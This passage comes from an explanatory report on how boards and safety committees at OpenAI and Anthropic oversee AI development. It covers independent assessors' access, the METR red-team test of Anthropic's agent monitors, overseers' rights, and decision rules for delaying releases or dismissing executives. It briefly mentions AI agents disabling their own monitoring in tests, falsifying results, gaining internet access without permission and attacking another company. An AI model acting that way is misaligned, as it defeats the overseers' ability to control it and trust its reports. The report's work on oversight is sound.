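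**Publication.** Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations may say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

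The restrictions matter less to the SSC than to the public, because the committee will receive all of Transluce's findings, unredacted, including those on internal models. This is the most useful term for part-time overseers in any of the agreements, because it gives them an account that executives have not edited, from a technically skilled group with no OpenAI salary. But the six weeks starting in early December end in mid-January 2027, and Kolter and Christiano will then have to read the findings with no known staff to help them.

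### What critics and OpenAI say about it

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to set up the programme, but said it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work. He cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is evidence of independence, although Goodfire could still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might receive another offer.

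Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack access would have been particularly valuable in June, when several people at the company each knew part of what the agents were doing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are sensible reasons to start small, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when the standards were no further advanced.

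A sharper dispute followed in early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine training, testing and internal use. OpenAI called the accusation a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

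The SSC could ask for the written scope, which would show who is right. Outsiders know about the dispute because Apollo kept the right to talk about the limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the deal. An assessor with that right is useful to overseers even when the company refuses its requests, because they find out which ones were refused.

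### Anthropic's pledge and its progress

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment is the best direct evidence that such work finds weaknesses, although it covered only part of one company's monitoring. The weaknesses were technical flaws, so they do not show that anyone had concealed anything.

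Amodei's pledge went further than Altman's in committing his company to an ongoing arrangement. The work has continued at least in part. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR said the assessment had raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI unaided. Such an unwelcome finding suggests that the review was serious. It is unclear whether METR had employee-like access, or whether Anthropic had agreed a standing protocol by early December. Anthropic's trustees could reasonably ask for both, and for a right to receive assessors' findings at the same time as the chief executive.

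Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI's SSC could give the findings influence by refusing to clear a model until assessors have had the access they asked for. Anthropic's trustees would find it harder to give findings that influence because they have no veto.

### Which rights expose which kinds of concealment

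An assessor's contract can end after six weeks, so overseers also need lasting rights of their own. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides a model for two of them, though Congress has given safety committees nothing similar. Under the act, the audit committee of a listed company can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them.

The rights depend on one another. Raw test results are of little use to a committee that has nobody to read them, and a budget to hire an analyst doesn't help much if the analyst can't log in to the test database. Overseers can learn from private talks with staff which records to ask for, then use those records to check what the staff said.

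In the table, "not known" means that neither the company nor the authorities have published such a right. The overseers may still have it under an unpublished agreement.

| Right | What it would expose | What it would miss | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety committee and Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Slanted framing, if the full report contradicts the summary | Anything staff discussed but never wrote down | Partly. The chair sees what the company's board sees on safety. | Partly. A voluntary policy sends them risk reports and staff comments. |
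| Raw test results | Omitted tests and misleading percentages | Tests that nobody ran, and results that a model falsified | Probably, through the nonprofit's "reasonable access" to research and models | Not known |
| Incident logs | Delay, by showing when staff first recorded a problem, and non-escalation | Incidents that nobody noticed or logged | Not known | Not known |
| Private talks with staff | Lies and omissions that a witness can contradict | Facts whose importance staff don't see, or are afraid to mention | Partly. The nonprofit has reasonable access to employees, but it is unclear whether executives can sit in. | Not known |
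| Own counsel | Lies, by taking formal statements and comparing them, and false claims about legal advice | Technical omissions that a lawyer would not recognise | Not known as a standing right, though a board committee hired WilmerHale in 2023 | Not known |
| Own budget | Nothing by itself, but it can pay for an analyst to look for omissions | Anything the analyst has no permission to see | Not known. The company must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources. | Not known |

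## When overseers should intervene and with what measure

Even a committee with its own analyst, raw test results and incident logs will usually have incomplete evidence when it has to decide what to do. If it acts early, it may hold up a safe model or punish an honest executive. If it waits for proof, the harm may happen first, or the board may be unable to remove the executive because staff and investors have become too attached to that person.

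Overseers can have information and still fail to act on it in time. US bank supervisors identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but did not escalate their response in time to prevent the banks from failing in March 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Bank Supervision* (2024) that the failures might cost the deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion. OpenAI's directors had nearly the opposite problem in November 2023, when they went straight to a dismissal without preparing for it.

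### How sure a board needs to be

Doctors face a similar choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the classic rule for this, which also works for boards. Let p be the probability that executives are hiding a serious problem. W is the cost of acting if they are not, and M is the net loss that the board avoids by acting if they are. Acting is better than doing nothing, on average, if

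p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose that, on an invented scale, M is 20 and the harm from dismissing an innocent chief executive is 10. The board should then dismiss only if p is above 10 / (10 + 20), or about 33%. If the harm from a short, needless delay to a release is 0.5, the threshold for a delay is 0.5 / (0.5 + 20), or about 2.4%.

A board that sees a 10% chance of concealment should therefore delay the release but not dismiss anyone. The delay gains 1.55 on average (10% of 20, minus 90% of 0.5), while a dismissal loses 7 (10% of 20, minus 90% of 10).

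The main assumption, that a delay would avert the same loss as a dismissal, is often wrong. The committee may learn nothing during the delay and clear the model anyway, and a dishonest executive could still mislead it about the next model. The table shows how the threshold for a delay rises as the delay becomes less effective.

| Share of the loss that a delay averts | M | Threshold for a delay |
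|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 2.4% |
| Half | 10 | 4.8% |
| A quarter | 5 | 9.1% |
| A tenth | 2 | 20% |

When overseers see a 10% chance of concealment, the delay is still barely worth it if it prevents a quarter of the loss, but not if it prevents only a tenth.

The 33% threshold compares dismissal with doing nothing, so it doesn't apply when the board could choose a delay instead, even a weak one. If the delay averts a quarter of the loss, choosing dismissal over it adds 9.5 to the cost of a mistake and 15 to the loss avoided. The board should then prefer dismissal only above 9.5 / (9.5 + 15), or about 39%.

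The result also depends on whose losses the directors count. Taylor estimated that most of the loss boards seem to attach to a dismissal is their own discomfort. If directors count a wrongful dismissal as a loss of 20 when the real loss is 10, they will wait until they are 50% sure.

A very large M causes the reverse problem. Someone who thinks a hidden fault could lead to a catastrophe might set M at 2,000, which would justify dismissal at a suspicion of 0.5%. No chief executive could survive that standard for long. But M should include only the loss that dismissal would prevent, and replacing one person may barely change the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody can measure M well, so the rule is more useful for comparing measures than for deciding exactly when to act.

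### Whether to find out more first

The simple rule assumes that the board can't learn anything more before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of a test, which gives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test first. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing, because a test is unlikely to change the decision.

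Suppose a board can commission an inquiry that always finds the truth and costs 1, including the cost of holding the release while it runs. If p is the probability of concealment, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20p, so the inquiry is better when p is above 5%. Immediate dismissal may be wrongful, which adds an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), so the inquiry is better than dismissal when p is below 90%. The board should therefore investigate when p is between 5% and 90%.

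In the earlier example of an independent channel, a flag raised the chance of concealment to 47%, which is above the 33% threshold. But dismissing the executive immediately would gain 4.1 on average, compared with 8.4 for holding an inquiry first and dismissing the executive only if it confirmed the suspicion.

If there is a one-in-four chance that the harm occurs before the inquiry ends, the higher threshold falls from 90% to 60%, which narrows the range. Investigators also make mistakes, which narrows it further. A board can widen the range again by stopping the dangerous activity while the investigators work, so it should often combine an inquiry with a delay.

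### A ladder of measures

The table lists seven measures, from mildest to most severe. A board doesn't have to try them in order, and it can use several at once.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | What must be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | A gap in the papers, or none at all if the question is routine | A deadline, and a named person who must sign the answer |
| Demand for raw data | A vague or late answer, or one that conflicts with another account | A right to the data, and somebody who can read it |
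| Outside inquiry | A specific contradiction that the records don't resolve | Counsel and investigators with no ties to the executives, a budget, and an order to preserve messages |
| Delayed release | A modest chance of a serious problem that more time could help to resolve | A list of what would end the delay, and a short explanation for staff and customers |
| Restricted authority | A documented misleading statement, or interference with a test or report | Somebody to take over the decisions in question, and counsel's advice on the executive's contract |
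| Suspension | Credible evidence of serious deception, or signs that the executive may destroy records or punish witnesses | An acting chief executive, counsel, a public statement, and people assigned to call staff and investors that day |
| Dismissal | A false statement or a pattern of them that outsiders can check, and normally the executive's reply | A willing successor, counsel, a public explanation with an example, and a plan for telling staff and investors |

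With a written question, as with the signed list of tests, an executive can no longer hide a result just by leaving it out. A committee could ask before every release whether any model had disabled its own monitoring in a test. Asking every time also protects sources, because executives would infer from a sudden question about logs that somebody had talked.

Restricting an executive's authority is useful when the board distrusts them on one subject but still wants them to run the company. For example, the board could let the chief executive keep control of sales and hiring but require the head of safety to send test reports straight to the committee.

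A delay needs a condition for ending it, or people will argue about when they have waited long enough. OpenAI set such a condition in September 2026, when it paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident that it had more safeguards, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. About a week later it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company could explain this delay in a sentence without accusing anybody, which is much harder to do with a suspension.

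Overseers differ in which measures they can take on their own. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can go as far as halting a release, but only the company's board can suspend or dismiss its chief executive. Anthropic's trustees can request information, but they would need the directors they elect for nearly any stronger measure. Both groups should decide in advance whom they would call, because they won't have time to work it out in the week before a release.

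Overseers can also rely on milder measures for too long. US bank supervisors can escalate from recommendations through "matters requiring immediate attention" to enforcement action. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked measurable criteria for when to escalate to enforcement, which could have contributed to the delay at Silicon Valley Bank. A safety committee could avoid some of this delay with a rule such as demanding the raw data whenever a written question goes unanswered for ten days.

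### Market Basket's second attempt

Arthur T. Demoulas, CEO of the supermarket chain Market Basket, told its board in 2012 that "there's only one boss in the company". A revolt by staff and customers undid his first dismissal in 2014. In 2025, a different board tried again to dismiss him, partly because he kept budgets and property deals secret from directors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Grocery Chain CEO Loses Fight With Sisters Over Ouster* (2026).

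This time the directors moved in stages. In May 2025 they suspended him and key members of his team, and had an outside law firm investigate. He responded with a public relations campaign against them. Mediation failed, and the investigation confirmed their concerns. They dismissed him in September (Valley News, 2026). In April 2026 a Delaware court upheld the board's actions in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026).

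The board suspended him before it investigated because several sources had warned that his allies were preparing another walkout and boycott. According to *No Advance Notice Required*, a summary of the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the court treated how much to find out before acting as a business judgment that courts are badly placed to make. Judges normally defer to such judgments if directors act rationally and in good faith. Another law firm's summary, Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), concludes that strong financial results do not protect a chief executive.

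The case is encouraging for safety boards because it shows that a Delaware corporation's board can remove a popular chief executive whose staff once forced his return. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations. But the chief executive's three sisters owned 60% of the shares and supported the board, whereas Anthropic's founders will hold just over half the votes on general matters. Supermarket managers are also easier to replace than leading AI researchers. And the court decided only that the directors had acted lawfully, as OpenAI's directors probably did in 2023.

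### Preparing for a dismissal

A board should choose an emergency successor every year, whether or not it suspects anything. The exercise is easy to justify because chief executives can fall ill, and a yearly routine won't alert anyone when the board does have suspicions. If the board later decides to dismiss the chief executive, it must tell the successor why and make sure they will defend the decision to staff, because someone who has agreed only to keep the company running may side with the old chief executive within days.

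Before a board meets to dismiss a chief executive, its lawyers need to plan how the directors will meet. Under Delaware law, directors don't have to give warning that they will discuss the chief executive's dismissal at a regular meeting. But the law firm Akin notes that lying or telling a misleading half-truth about the meeting may let a court undo the decision. In 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court agreed that deception was enough to invalidate a boardroom coup at the software company QLess, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog (2021). Directors can therefore keep quiet about their plans, but they can't call the chief executive to an emergency meeting on a false pretext.

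The Market Basket ruling also let directors gather information outside meetings, as long as they reported what mattered to the full board and gave it a real chance to deliberate. They could leave out a director whom they reasonably expected to pass secrets to the chief executive. This helps a board that includes the executive's allies, though excluding everyone who might disagree would be risky.

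The public explanation should contain at least one fact that outsiders can check. The best choice is probably a fact that many people knew, rather than the most shocking one, because it doesn't point to a single source. A statement such as "the chief executive told us on 3 March that the review was complete, and the review's records show that it began on 10 March" is short, and a sceptical engineer can understand it. If the only good evidence would expose a witness, the board should ask the witness before using it, or look for the same fact in the company's records.

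Contact with staff and investors is the hardest part to prepare, because anyone the board tells early may warn the executive. A reasonable compromise is to prepare a list of people for directors to call within an hour of the vote, including the heads of research, the largest investors and the main suppliers of computing power. The successor would speak to all staff the same day. If employees are waiting to sell shares, the board should be able to tell them whether the sale will go ahead.

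### How often to meet

AI models change a great deal between the meetings of an ordinary board. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Over the three months between quarterly meetings, horizons therefore grow by a factor of

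2^(3 / 3.6) ≈ 1.8

At that pace, a horizon of 15 hours at one board meeting grows to about 27 hours by the next. If the board met monthly, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.2 between meetings.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10% change in either direction would mean that the horizons grow by a factor of between about 1.7 and 1.9 each quarter.

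The growth in time horizons is hard to interpret, but it suggests to a committee that a safety assessment can go out of date within one quarter, even if real work improves more slowly than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples are not always equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That matters less now that the best models are well past 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to regular. A longer horizon also doesn't measure danger or dishonesty.

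Boards that meet more often also hear bad news sooner. If reports arrive at random times, the average wait is 45 days for a quarterly meeting and 15 days for a monthly one. Frequent regular meetings also give directors more chances to lawfully raise a chief executive's conduct without warning.

Even 15 days is too long to wait when an agent is attacking another company. A committee could let any two members halt a test or release for seven days, after which the halt would lapse unless the full committee confirmed it. Two busy people can usually join a call within a day, and the short limit reduces the harm from a mistaken halt. The committee could then keep its monthly meetings for ordinary oversight.

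### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a rule that a particular event leads to a particular response. The stopping rules that monitoring committees use in drug trials are an example. A trigger saves overseers from arguing about how serious a problem is while executives are pressing them to decide. It also makes action less personal, because a committee that stops a test under an agreed rule isn't accusing anyone of lying.

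US banking shows why overseers might want triggers that require them to act, and how they can choose bad ones. In *Bank Supervision: Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed* (1991), GAO reviewed 72 cases in which regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. It concluded that they should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. Since 1991, Congress has required regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls.

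Yet more than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Capital was the wrong thing to watch because problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear first. By the time capital falls, the bank may be past saving, as GAO explained in a passage quoted by American Banker. GAO has since recommended earlier triggers, based on signs such as poor management or too much lending of one kind. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on that recommendation.

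For an AI developer, a public accident is the equivalent of falling capital. Earlier signs include a team switching off monitoring, a model gaining internet access without permission, and staff losing control of a server during a test, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026. Any of these could trigger a halt to the tests until the committee had reviewed what happened.

Triggers can cover failures to disclose information as well as signs of danger. A committee could automatically hold a release if a test on the signed list has no result, or if an incident reached the committee more than five days after staff logged it. These rules depend on dates and lists, so members can apply them without judging anyone's motives.

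Executives can game any fixed rule. If a serious incident triggers a halt, staff may start to rate serious incidents as moderate. If the limit is 10% of trials, somebody may add easy trials until the figure falls to 9%. Executives may also treat a result just below the limit as proof that the committee has no grounds to object. Overseers can make this harder by controlling the definitions, checking a random sample of incidents that staff rated as minor, and keeping the right to act even when no trigger has been met, as the SSC does. Rules about dates are harder to bend than rules about severity, though an employee can still wait a week before logging an incident.

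Another objection is that people stop taking frequent delays seriously. If ten independent triggers each gave a false alarm on 5% of releases, they would needlessly delay about 40% of releases (1 − 0.95^10). Engineers would see the committee as an obstacle, and executives would build the delay into their schedules and stop asking what had caused it. Everyone might then treat a delay caused by a real problem as routine.

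The decision rule can account for this because W includes lost credibility. If W for a delay is 2 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 9.1%, and a 10% suspicion only just justifies a delay. If the delay also averts only a quarter of the loss, the threshold is 29%, and a committee with a 10% suspicion should look for another measure. Two formal delays, the number Kolter described in court, are unlikely to have worn out anyone's patience. A committee that expects to intervene more often could use a few well-chosen triggers and respond first with a 48-hour check of the records, imposing a longer delay only if the check finds something.
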